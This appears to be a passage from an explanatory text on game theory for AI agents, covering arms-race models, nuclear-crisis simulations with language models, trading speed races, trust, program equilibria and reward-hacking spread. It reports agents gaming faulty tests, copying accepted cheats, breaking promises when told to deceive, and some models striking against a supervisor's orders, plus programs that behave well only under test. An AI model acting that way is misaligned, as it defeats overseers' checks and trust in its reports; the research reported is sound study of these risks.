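The left-hand sides are the rates at which spending changes. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each nation raises its spending in response to the other's arms, and m and n measure how strongly it cuts back as its own burden grows. The constants g and h represent grievances or ambitions that would lead each nation to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

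In the first row below, a and b are 0.2 and m and n are 0.3. In the second row, a and b are 0.3 and m and n are 0.2. In both rows, g and h are 5 and both nations start with no arms, so the nations always spend the same amount as each other.

| | ab | mn | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reactions | 0.04 | 0.09 | 20 | 32 | 43 | 49 |
| Strong reactions | 0.09 | 0.04 | 32 | 86 | 319 | 2,680 |

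The first race settles at 50, but the second never settles. To see why, suppose the first nation adds one unit and keeps it. The second eventually adds b/n units in response, and the first then adds a/m units for each of those, so one full round of reactions turns one unit into ab/(mn). If ab is less than mn, each round is smaller than the last, and the first nation's spending settles at (ah + ng)/(mn − ab). If ab is greater than mn, each round is larger and spending grows without limit.

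Because only the product ab matters, calming one nation can be enough to settle the race. If a falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the second race and nothing else changes, ab drops to 0.03 and the race settles, though at the high levels of 150 and 250. When reactions are strong, the starting point matters too. With goodwill instead of grievance (g and h are −5), the two nations disarm completely if both start at 40 and race without limit if both start at 60.

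In Richardson's model, nations follow a fixed rule that doesn't consider whether the next weapon is worth buying. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, an agent that did consider whether more spending was worthwhile began to cut back once its rival had spent more than 25. Richardson's equations have also had limited success fitting real conflicts, so they are more useful for showing why some races stop than for forecasting one.

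A more recent model, in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), describes an arms race between attackers and defenders who both use AI agents. Each side's capabilities grow in response to the other's. A defender that relies on detecting attacks has to improve its detection every time the attacker gets better, while one that removes a dangerous function from its systems no longer has to race over that function. The numbers in the model are illustrative and do not come from real attacks.

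### Threats meant to make the rival yield

In chicken, each driver tries to make the other swerve. With the earlier payoffs, where a crash scores 0, driving on is the better choice if the other driver is more than 50% likely to swerve. If a crash scores −50, that threshold rises to 98%. A driver who wants to win must therefore convince the other that it won't swerve, for instance by visibly throwing its steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

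States can make the same kind of commitment a step at a time. Each public threat or troop movement makes it harder to back down later, which makes the threat more believable.

Reassurance works when a rival is acting out of fear, because a state that expects peace prefers to wait. In a game of chicken, however, it encourages the rival not to back down. Firmness may win a game of chicken, but it confirms the suspicions of a frightened rival. A government, or an agent advising one, may not know whether its rival is frightened or playing chicken.

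### Early crisis simulations

The best-known early test of language models in this setting is a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models played the leaders of invented nations. Their actions ranged from trade talks to cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes, and another language model worked out the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models showed statistically significant escalation early on, and that some of the increases were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some.

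Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now outdated. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not prevent this.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026) ran a longer and more structured test in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

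On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides acted simultaneously. They chose from 30 options, scored on a scale that the models couldn't see. The options ran from complete surrender (−95) through a return to pre-crisis positions (0), all-out conventional war (100) and a limited nuclear strike (450) to full nuclear war (1,000). Nuclear-level actions began at 125, with hints about using the weapons, and each had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

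Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns.

| Model | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached 1,000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

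The percentages are shares of 14 appearances per model, with both sides of its game against itself counted. The wins leave those games out.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, counting every game in which at least one side reached 450 or higher. That figure is an upper limit because two of the higher options are only threats. The option at 850 threatens to destroy cities unless the rival surrenders, and the one at 950 threatens a final strike. A player that jumped straight to 850 would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons without firing one. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT there twice, from 725 and 950.

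Eight of the 30 options were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Threats seldom made the rival back down. The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level and 27% of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". For actions of 450 or higher, the rate was 18% by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

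Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the count of explicit threats doesn't establish this. It groups rivals that escalated with rivals that stayed where they were. It also includes no comparison with turns without threats, so the 27% compliance rate could be higher or lower than usual. GPT also made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out, so the low rate may mostly reflect GPT's low credibility.

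### What deadlines changed

GPT usually held back and lost in games without a deadline. When there was a deadline, it won three-quarters of its games, and its typical peak level rose from 175 to 900. It reached level 450 in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. In one scenario, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win all the mining rights in a disputed region. GPT was behind Claude on that last turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons, ordered a limited strike and won.

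GPT's earlier restraint may have helped it, because its rivals had learned to expect restraint. In two games, Gemini cited GPT's record of not following through just before GPT escalated and won.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, however, so the time limit may not be the whole cause. All the games without a deadline were about alliances or a shift in power between the two states. The scenarios with deadlines included one in which the enemy was about to launch a first strike and another in which defeat meant the destruction of the regime. The text of the regime scenario included the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges this problem, but also reports that GPT held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds where nothing enforced the deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

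The number of games is also small. GPT went from no wins in four games to six in eight, and Claude fell from six wins in six to two in six. Each change has a p-value of about 0.06 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. The two results overlap, since three of Claude's losses were GPT's wins. The change in how far GPT escalated is clearer than the change in who won.

### Could restraint have paid?

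The rules made restraint a poor choice. The side that chose the more forceful action took territory from the other in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points ended the game immediately. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out.

Suppose each side can choose only a low or a high level of force, and a side that chooses high while the other chooses low gains two points of territory.

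| | Rival stays low | Rival goes high |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay low** | 0 | −2 |
| **Go high** | +2 | 0 |

Going high was dominant, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma. But both sides got the same score from mutual escalation as from mutual restraint, so restraint offered no joint gain, and this isn't a social dilemma by the definition used so far. Escalation wore down both sides' forces, but those losses mattered only if they affected later turns, and the rules had no penalty for killing people. On the last turn of a game with a deadline, a losing side could therefore use nuclear weapons without hurting its score.

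Threats also worked differently from those in chicken, where a threat helps only if the rival yields. In Payne's game, a more forceful option took territory whether or not the rival yielded. This applied to threats against cities once either side had used a nuclear weapon, so a player could win with threats that never changed the rival's behaviour.

The same goes for the accidents. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions included a suggestion to consider doing so. That silence could be disastrous in a real crisis, but in these games territory had already changed hands by accident, and an explanation would not have won anything back for either side.

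The signals are also hard to interpret because it is unclear when the rival saw them. Payne describes Claude as building trust with honest signals at low levels of escalation and then exceeding its signals at higher levels, as it did in 70% of its mid-level actions. But according to the description of the turn order, the rival saw each signal only afterwards, alongside the action it accompanied. If so, a false signal could have misled the rival only about later actions. Another passage, however, treats the signals as a way to communicate within the turn.

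The models were free to care about more than territory, and their choices differed. In the scenario about alliances, Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT played the same scenario for all 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons, and one of them ended with a slight loss of territory. Payne calls this a stalemate caused by passivity, but it was also the outcome that most people living in those two countries would have wanted.

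The tournament is decent evidence that these models will use simulated nuclear weapons when the rules reward it, and that restraint in one scenario may not carry over to another. It can't show whether they would escalate when peace would be better for both sides. A fairer test would score two peaceful states above two devastated ones and tell the players how these outcomes are scored.

### Asking one question at a time

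*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models without a rival or a score. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. In these 76, a model recommended one of five actions to a real nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers across all topics.

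Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up between 8% and 22% of answers depending on the model. Nuclear use and threats together ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

These rates are far lower than Payne's partly because they are per decision rather than per game. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns with two choices in each. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of the games would contain at least one. Payne's figure was 95%, so the scoring, the losing positions or the rival's moves probably raised the rate as well.

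Jensen and colleagues asked each model the same question five times, so they could measure how consistently it answered, which was not possible with Payne's 21 games. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such questions produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. Playing one game per pairing and scenario, as Payne did, is therefore a weak basis for describing a model's strategic character.

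The models' answers varied widely with the state seeking advice. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect the states' real policies, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. This increased nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The language of the question can also matter, and all of these questions were in English.

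GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, and a 4-point rise is tiny compared with how much its behavior changed under Payne's deadlines. Alarming words alone probably don't explain that change. The benchmark had no deadline and no territory to lose, so it can't show which of those does.

The benchmark doesn't test whether rivals escalate in response to each other, because nobody answers the model's move. It also has no human answers for comparison, though Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The fixed options left out some sensible choices. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

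Neither study proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear use, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of that decision. The more immediate worry is that models will help draw up the options people choose from.

### Races between trading algorithms

Outside simulations, the best-measured escalation among automated systems is the race for speed in financial markets. When news changes what a share is worth, offers to buy or sell at the old price remain open for a moment. The first firm to reach them profits, and a firm that arrives a millionth of a second later gets nothing.

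The economists Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races with 2015 data from the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts that ordinary trading records leave out. A typical large company's shares had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only half of the smallest possible price step, but the researchers estimated that races were worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets.

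Other investors pay for this, because firms that post offers to trade have to charge more to cover their losses to the fastest firms. The races worked like a tax of about half a cent on every $100 traded. Without them, the cost of trading immediately would have been about 17% lower.

The firms also spend money competing for this $5 billion prize. Around 2010, Spread Networks laid a straighter cable between Chicago and New York for about $300 million. It cut a message's round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13, but microwave links were soon faster. Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim found that price gaps between two closely linked investments, one traded in each city, typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. The profit from each gap hardly changed. The firms had become much faster without enlarging the prize, and the money spent on a cable that is no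 longer the fastest can't be recovered, like a losing bid in the dollar auction. Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with an auction every tenth of a second or so, which would make a lead of a few millionths of a second almost worthless.

This evidence is about older automation. The programs in these races follow rules that their owners wrote and tested in advance, and a language model takes at least a thousand times longer to produce a single word than a whole race lasts. People at the trading firms, not the programs, decided to pay for faster cables and radio towers. The measurements show that automated competition can support a costly race for years when the fastest competitor wins the whole prize, but they don't show whether language-model agents would start such a race or know when to stop.

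## What agents know about each other

The trading firms in a speed race know roughly how much winning is worth to their rivals. An AI agent that meets a stranger's agent may know much less about it. If two assistants share an online service, one may not know how badly a slowdown would hurt the other's user (the other's payoffs), how many requests the other sent yesterday (its past actions), how many it is sending now (its present actions), or whether a sudden burst of requests was deliberate or caused by a bug (its intention).

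An agent that doesn't know another agent's payoffs can't tell whether the other faces a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken. If it can't see the other's past actions, it can't reciprocate them, which is why some markets keep reputation records. It usually has to guess the other's current action, because both choose at the same time. If it mistakes an accident for an attack, it may retaliate against a partner that meant to cooperate.

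### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Let p be the probability, in an agent's view, that its partner will cooperate. Cooperating then earns pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting earns pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the gain from joining a cooperative partner and the right side is the loss from cooperating alone, each weighted by its probability. In a stag hunt both brackets are positive, so solving for p gives

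p ≥ (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T)).

In the game used in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), everyone gets 10 points if all the players hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3. With two players, R is 10, S is 0, and T and P are both 3, so the threshold is 3/(3 + 7), or 30%.

The actual game has four players, and an agent that hunts the stag needs the other three to join in. If it thinks each of them is 70% likely to do so, independently, the chance that all three will is 34%. Hunting the stag is then worth 3.4 points on average, more than the 3 points for a hare, so the agent should hunt the stag. If its trust in each of them falls to 65%, the chance drops to 27% and the stag is worth only 2.7 points on average, so the agent should hunt a hare. When all four agents reason this way, that drop of five percentage points in trust lowers each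 agent's score from 10 points to 3, although the payoffs haven't changed. The agents then see one another hunting hares, which confirms their distrust.

Doubts about payoffs can do the same damage. If each agent thinks there is a 35% chance that a partner has different payoffs and always prefers hares, its trust in that partner can't exceed 65%. All four agents will then hunt hares, even if none of them has those payoffs.

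Agents need less trust in each other if their group can succeed despite a defector. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies stag hunts that succeed once a set number of players take part. If three hunters out of four were enough here, an agent would need to think each of the others only about 36% likely to hunt, instead of 67%. Both figures assume that the others decide independently. If the other three are copies of one model and always choose alike, 30% is enough.

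Models differ widely in how often they take the risk of cooperating. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on high-stakes scenarios built on simple one-round games, with each model playing both sides. In 317 stag hunts, the models reached the best joint outcome 57% of the time on average, but the rate was 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 85% for Gemini 3 Flash. A Gemini agent that assumed a Grok partner was as likely to cooperate as itself would therefore trust that partner too much.

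In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, no level of trust is enough to make cooperation the better choice. R − T is negative, so the left side of the first inequality is never above zero. The right side is never below zero, and the two are never both zero, so the inequality can't hold. For the two burglars, the formula gives a required trust of 5/(5 − 1), or 125%. With some payoffs it gives a negative number, but dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so cooperation is still never the better choice. Even an agent that is certain its partner will hold back gains by flooding the service. Trust can help only if something else changes, for example if the agents might play another round.

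### Mistakes and retaliation

With more rounds, an agent can respond to what its partner did. A strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two assistants that use it will hold back forever if neither makes a mistake. The sequence below uses the payoffs from the original flooding game. A bug makes A flood the service in round 3, and another makes B flood it in round 7.

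| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 2, 2 |
| 2 | Holds back | Holds back | 2, 2 |
| 3 | Floods by mistake | Holds back | 3, 0 |
| 4 | Holds back | Floods | 0, 3 |
| 5 | Floods | Holds back | 3, 0 |
| 6 | Holds back | Floods | 0, 3 |
| 7 | Floods | Floods by mistake | 1, 1 |
| 8 | Floods | Floods | 1, 1 |

After the first mistake, the assistants take turns punishing each other for the previous punishment. After the second, both flood at the same time and keep flooding until another mistake changes the pattern. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the mistakes are. Each assistant averages 1.5 points, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) traces the discovery of this weakness to a 1985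 paper by Per Molander.

A more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, lets some defections go unpunished. If 1% of moves are mistakes and each assistant overlooks a third of the other's defections, they hold back in 97% of moves, compared with 50% under ordinary tit-for-tat. A partner that always floods gets 3 points a third of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.67, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual restraint. But if the assistant overlooked more than half of all defections, constant flooding would score higher than restraint.

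An agent can also try to work out what its partner meant to do. Suppose 10% of moves come out as the opposite of what the agent intended. An agent that was 95% sure its partner meant to cooperate should still think, after seeing one defection, that there is a 68% chance it was a mistake. If the agent was only 85% sure beforehand, the chance is 39%. A mistake is the more likely explanation only when prior trust is greater than one minus the error rate, here 90%. The rarer mistakes are, the more an agent must have trusted its partner beforehand to conclude that a defection was probably an accident.

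Mahadew and Shock tested this kind of reasoning with simple learning programs, not language models, in games of 5,000 rounds. Two programs that inferred each other's intentions did better at a 5% error rate than two that took every move at face value. But between error rates of 10% and 15%, their cooperation fell to about a quarter of rounds. They could still tell accidents from hostility, but each had started to retaliate deliberately, and the other correctly detected this. Cooperation did not collapse in this way when the partner used a fixed tit-for-tat strategy.

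Programs did better when they updated their model of the partner less often. In a smaller set of test runs with a 10% error rate, those that updated every 50 rounds averaged 2.76 points a round, close to the 3 available from full cooperation, while those that updated every 5 rounds averaged 1.93. The more frequent updates led programs to mistake chance runs of errors for a change in the partner's strategy.

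Language models can fall into the same pattern. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of Gemma-3-12B agents play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a 10% chance that each move would flip. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, much like A and B above. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. Because the first defection here was deliberate, an honest explanation might not have reassured the partner.

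When ordinary self-interested agents could send messages, their chance of resuming cooperation after both had defected rose from 9% to 22% a round. That is still low, and the experiment used only one small model. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent recovered much faster. It retaliated against a hostile move that the experimenters had inserted, then returned to cooperation as soon as the opponent made a large concession. This was a single test, but it suggests that a costly concession can serve as an apology. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, by contrast, no model told its rival that an escalation had been an accident.

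### Agents that can read each other's code

Computer programs could avoid some of this guesswork by reading each other's code. Suppose each user in the flooding game submits a program that reads the other user's program before it acts. One possible program holds back if the other program is identical to itself and floods otherwise. If both users submit it, both get 2 points. A user who switches to any other program faces flooding and gets at most 1 point. Neither user gains by switching, so mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, even in a single round.

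This works because a user who changes their program's behaviour also changes how the other program responds. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to papers from 1984 and 1988. The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named such outcomes program equilibria in 2004.

Requiring identical code is fragile, because two programs that differ only in their comments would flood. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two alternatives. The first is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. The reasoning looks circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two such programs do cooperate. However, it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network.

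The other alternative is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, so each one cooperates without simulating with a small probability, say 5%, and simulates otherwise. The chain of simulations then ends after 19 steps on average. The program that ends the chain cooperates, so all the others do too. The method works even on programs nobody can interpret, but it also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

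None of these methods guarantees a good outcome. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the flooding game, those outcomes include mutual flooding.

The code an agent sees must be the code that determines the other agent's behaviour. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if both players can change their programs' behaviour without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes (without randomising) are those of the ordinary game. A program that behaves well only when it recognises a test would have this effect.

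Results in practice have been less impressive than the theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read their opponents' code, but the top finishers ignored it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read 239 strategies and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was correct up to 88% of the time. Newer models are probably better, but the task was also easy, because the models didn't have to predict how a strategy treats a partner that defects.

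In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi K2 agents write ten successive versions of their programs for repeated games. The first versions inspected their opponents' code the most, and later versions did so much less. Since the agents could see how earlier games had gone, simple rules based on past moves worked well enough. Reading code probably matters more when agents meet only once.

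### How an accepted cheat spreads

Bad behaviour can also spread when agents see more of what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

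Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, marked as accepted if they passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. This gap may overstate the record's effect, because the problems on which nobody had yet cheated may have been less tempting. A later experiment made a fairer comparison by planting the cheats in the record.

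| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | With one accepted cheat | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a code project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No agent copied the cheat. This agrees with Vaid's result for Claude, though it seems to conflict with the 94% figure. Claude's resistance may not carry over between settings, however. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

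Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did when the same cheat was marked as accepted.

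### Payoffs, norms or imitation?

One agent's cheating changed what its teammates knew, but it didn't affect what they could earn, because the tests judged each submission separately. An honest agent lost nothing when a teammate cheated, so this is not a race to the bottom of the kind described earlier.

Agents' beliefs about what code would be accepted still mattered. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so. Among team agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

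Vaid favours a related explanation, that agents treat the acceptance of cheating as permission to cheat. People break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, and models trained on human text may have learned to do the same. In support of this, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was identical. But the line also mentioned a penalty for the cheater, so it changed the expected payoff as well as the apparent norm.

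Imitation explains the cheating that happened without approval. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. No honest solution could pass, so a teammate's cheat showed agents a method that did. In the first experiment, showing an agent such a method without naming its source raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and crediting the method to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. The agents copied the idea from the example but wrote their own code.

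The method and the approval both seem to matter, but the experiments can't fully separate approval from expected reward. A better test would have a project lead approve of a cheat that earns nothing and disapprove of one that passes. Usefully for anyone running a team of agents, the habit of cheating mostly stayed within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

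Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that picked up exploits from one another through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade.

### When more information helps and when it harms

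Evidence that the other side will cooperate can sustain cooperation in a stag hunt, but it can backfire in chicken, as reassurance between rival states can. Cobben and colleagues added messages or contracts to their scenarios by describing them in the prompt. In chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight, and the other side did the same.

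Stating the payoffs as numbers also lowered the rate of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, by 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. The stories already made clear which outcomes were better, so the numbers added little information, but they seem to have led the models to treat the situation as a contest.

Messages let honest agents explain themselves, but they also help dishonest ones. Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed some agents to deceive, and those agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the two-player game, a victim could respond by withholding cooperation. In a four-player game with a shared resource, withholding cooperation would hurt everyone, and a lone deceiver among three well-meaning agents earned 7.13 points a round with messages, compared with 3.76 without.

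Better information can also help the agents who have it and harm others. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency let programs sustain more cooperation. That is harmful if the programs are supposed to report each other's misconduct and they cooperate by keeping quiet. Buyers who compare more sellers get lower prices, but in *Agent Bazaar* this also drove sellers into bankruptcy.

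Agents sometimes do best if each has only part of the information. Robert Aumann showed this in 1974, and his idea applies to the chicken version of the flooding game, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. A mediator picks one of three plans at random: both assistants hold back, only A floods, or only B floods. It then tells each assistant only its own part. If A is told to hold back, B is equally likely to be holding back or flooding, so A expects 1.5 points whether or not it obeys and has no reason to disobey. If A is told to flood, it knows B is holding back, so it does better by obeying. Each assistant averages 2 points, compared with 1.5 if both simply flood half the time. But if the mediator told both assistants that the plan was for both to hold back, each would know it could gain by flooding, and if both flooded, both would get nothing.

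## Repeated play, reputation and binding agreements

A mediator that only makes recommendations, like the one in the chicken example, isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because flooding remains the dominant action whatever it recommends. Tewolde and colleagues point out that non-binding messages fail for the same reason. For an agent to choose restraint, it must expect a later benefit from restraint or a penalty for flooding.

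### The threat of permanent defection

Suppose two assistants play the flooding game repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. Each holds back until one of them floods, and both flood in every round after that. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

If both keep holding back, each gets R in every round. The second round happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is

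R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

An assistant that floods now gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2.

| δ | Average number of rounds | Total from holding back | Total from flooding now |
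|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 12 |

The threat is credible because an assistant that resumed holding back while the other did not would get 0 instead of 1. For the two burglars, the threshold is only 1/3, because each would lose so much if the other turned permanently hostile.

Impatience lowers the effective δ. If an agent values a payoff in the next round at 60% of the same payoff now, and the chance of a next round is 80%, the δ in the formula is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is just too low.

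Grim trigger also punishes accidental flooding permanently. If each assistant floods by mistake in 1% of rounds, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average before it ends for good. When δ is well above the threshold, a shorter punishment is enough to deter flooding. At δ = 0.8, an assistant loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 points over two rounds of mutual flooding, more than the 1 point it gained.

### A known last round

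The threat fails if both assistants know that round 10 is the last. Nothing they do in round 10 can be punished, so both flood. Since they will flood in round 10 regardless, holding back in round 9 brings no later benefit, so they flood in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A known maximum number of rounds has the same effect, even if the game may stop earlier. Deadlines also made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive in Payne's crisis games.

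People often cooperate even when the number of rounds is fixed, as many pairs did in Potters and Suetens' experiment. Backward induction rules out cooperation only if each player is sure that the other will follow it to the end. A player who thinks the partner might return a favour has reason to cooperate early and defect only near the end.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

Grim trigger is one application of the folk theorem. In the flooding game, the theorem implies that if δ is close enough to 1, an equilibrium can support any average payoffs the game can produce, provided each player gets more than under mutual flooding. Mutual restraint meets this condition, but so do many unequal arrangements. Mutual flooding in every round is also an equilibrium, however high δ is.

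The theorem therefore shows which outcomes can last, but it takes an experiment to find out which one a particular pair of agents will reach. *How language model agents reshape price competition* makes this distinction for pricing agents, and it applies equally to assistants sharing a service.

### Six models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. They instructed every agent to maximise its own points and ran the models against one another in all combinations, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

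The agents played four games. The prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. In a public goods game, each of three players chose whether to put a point into a pot, which grew by half and was then split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. Both received the lower number, but the player who named it got 2 more and the other got 2 less, so each wanted to name a number just below the other's. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more with a second player, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

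Each game had a version with no mechanism and versions with the following additions.

- **Repetition.** The agents kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds, and knew that there was an 80% chance of another round.
- **Reputation.** Partners changed at random every round, and agents saw their new partners' recent history. An extended version also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
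- **Mediator.** An agent could let a third party choose its action. The mediator's plan was public and could depend on who else had delegated.
- **Contract.** The agents could agree on payments to one another that depended on their actions.

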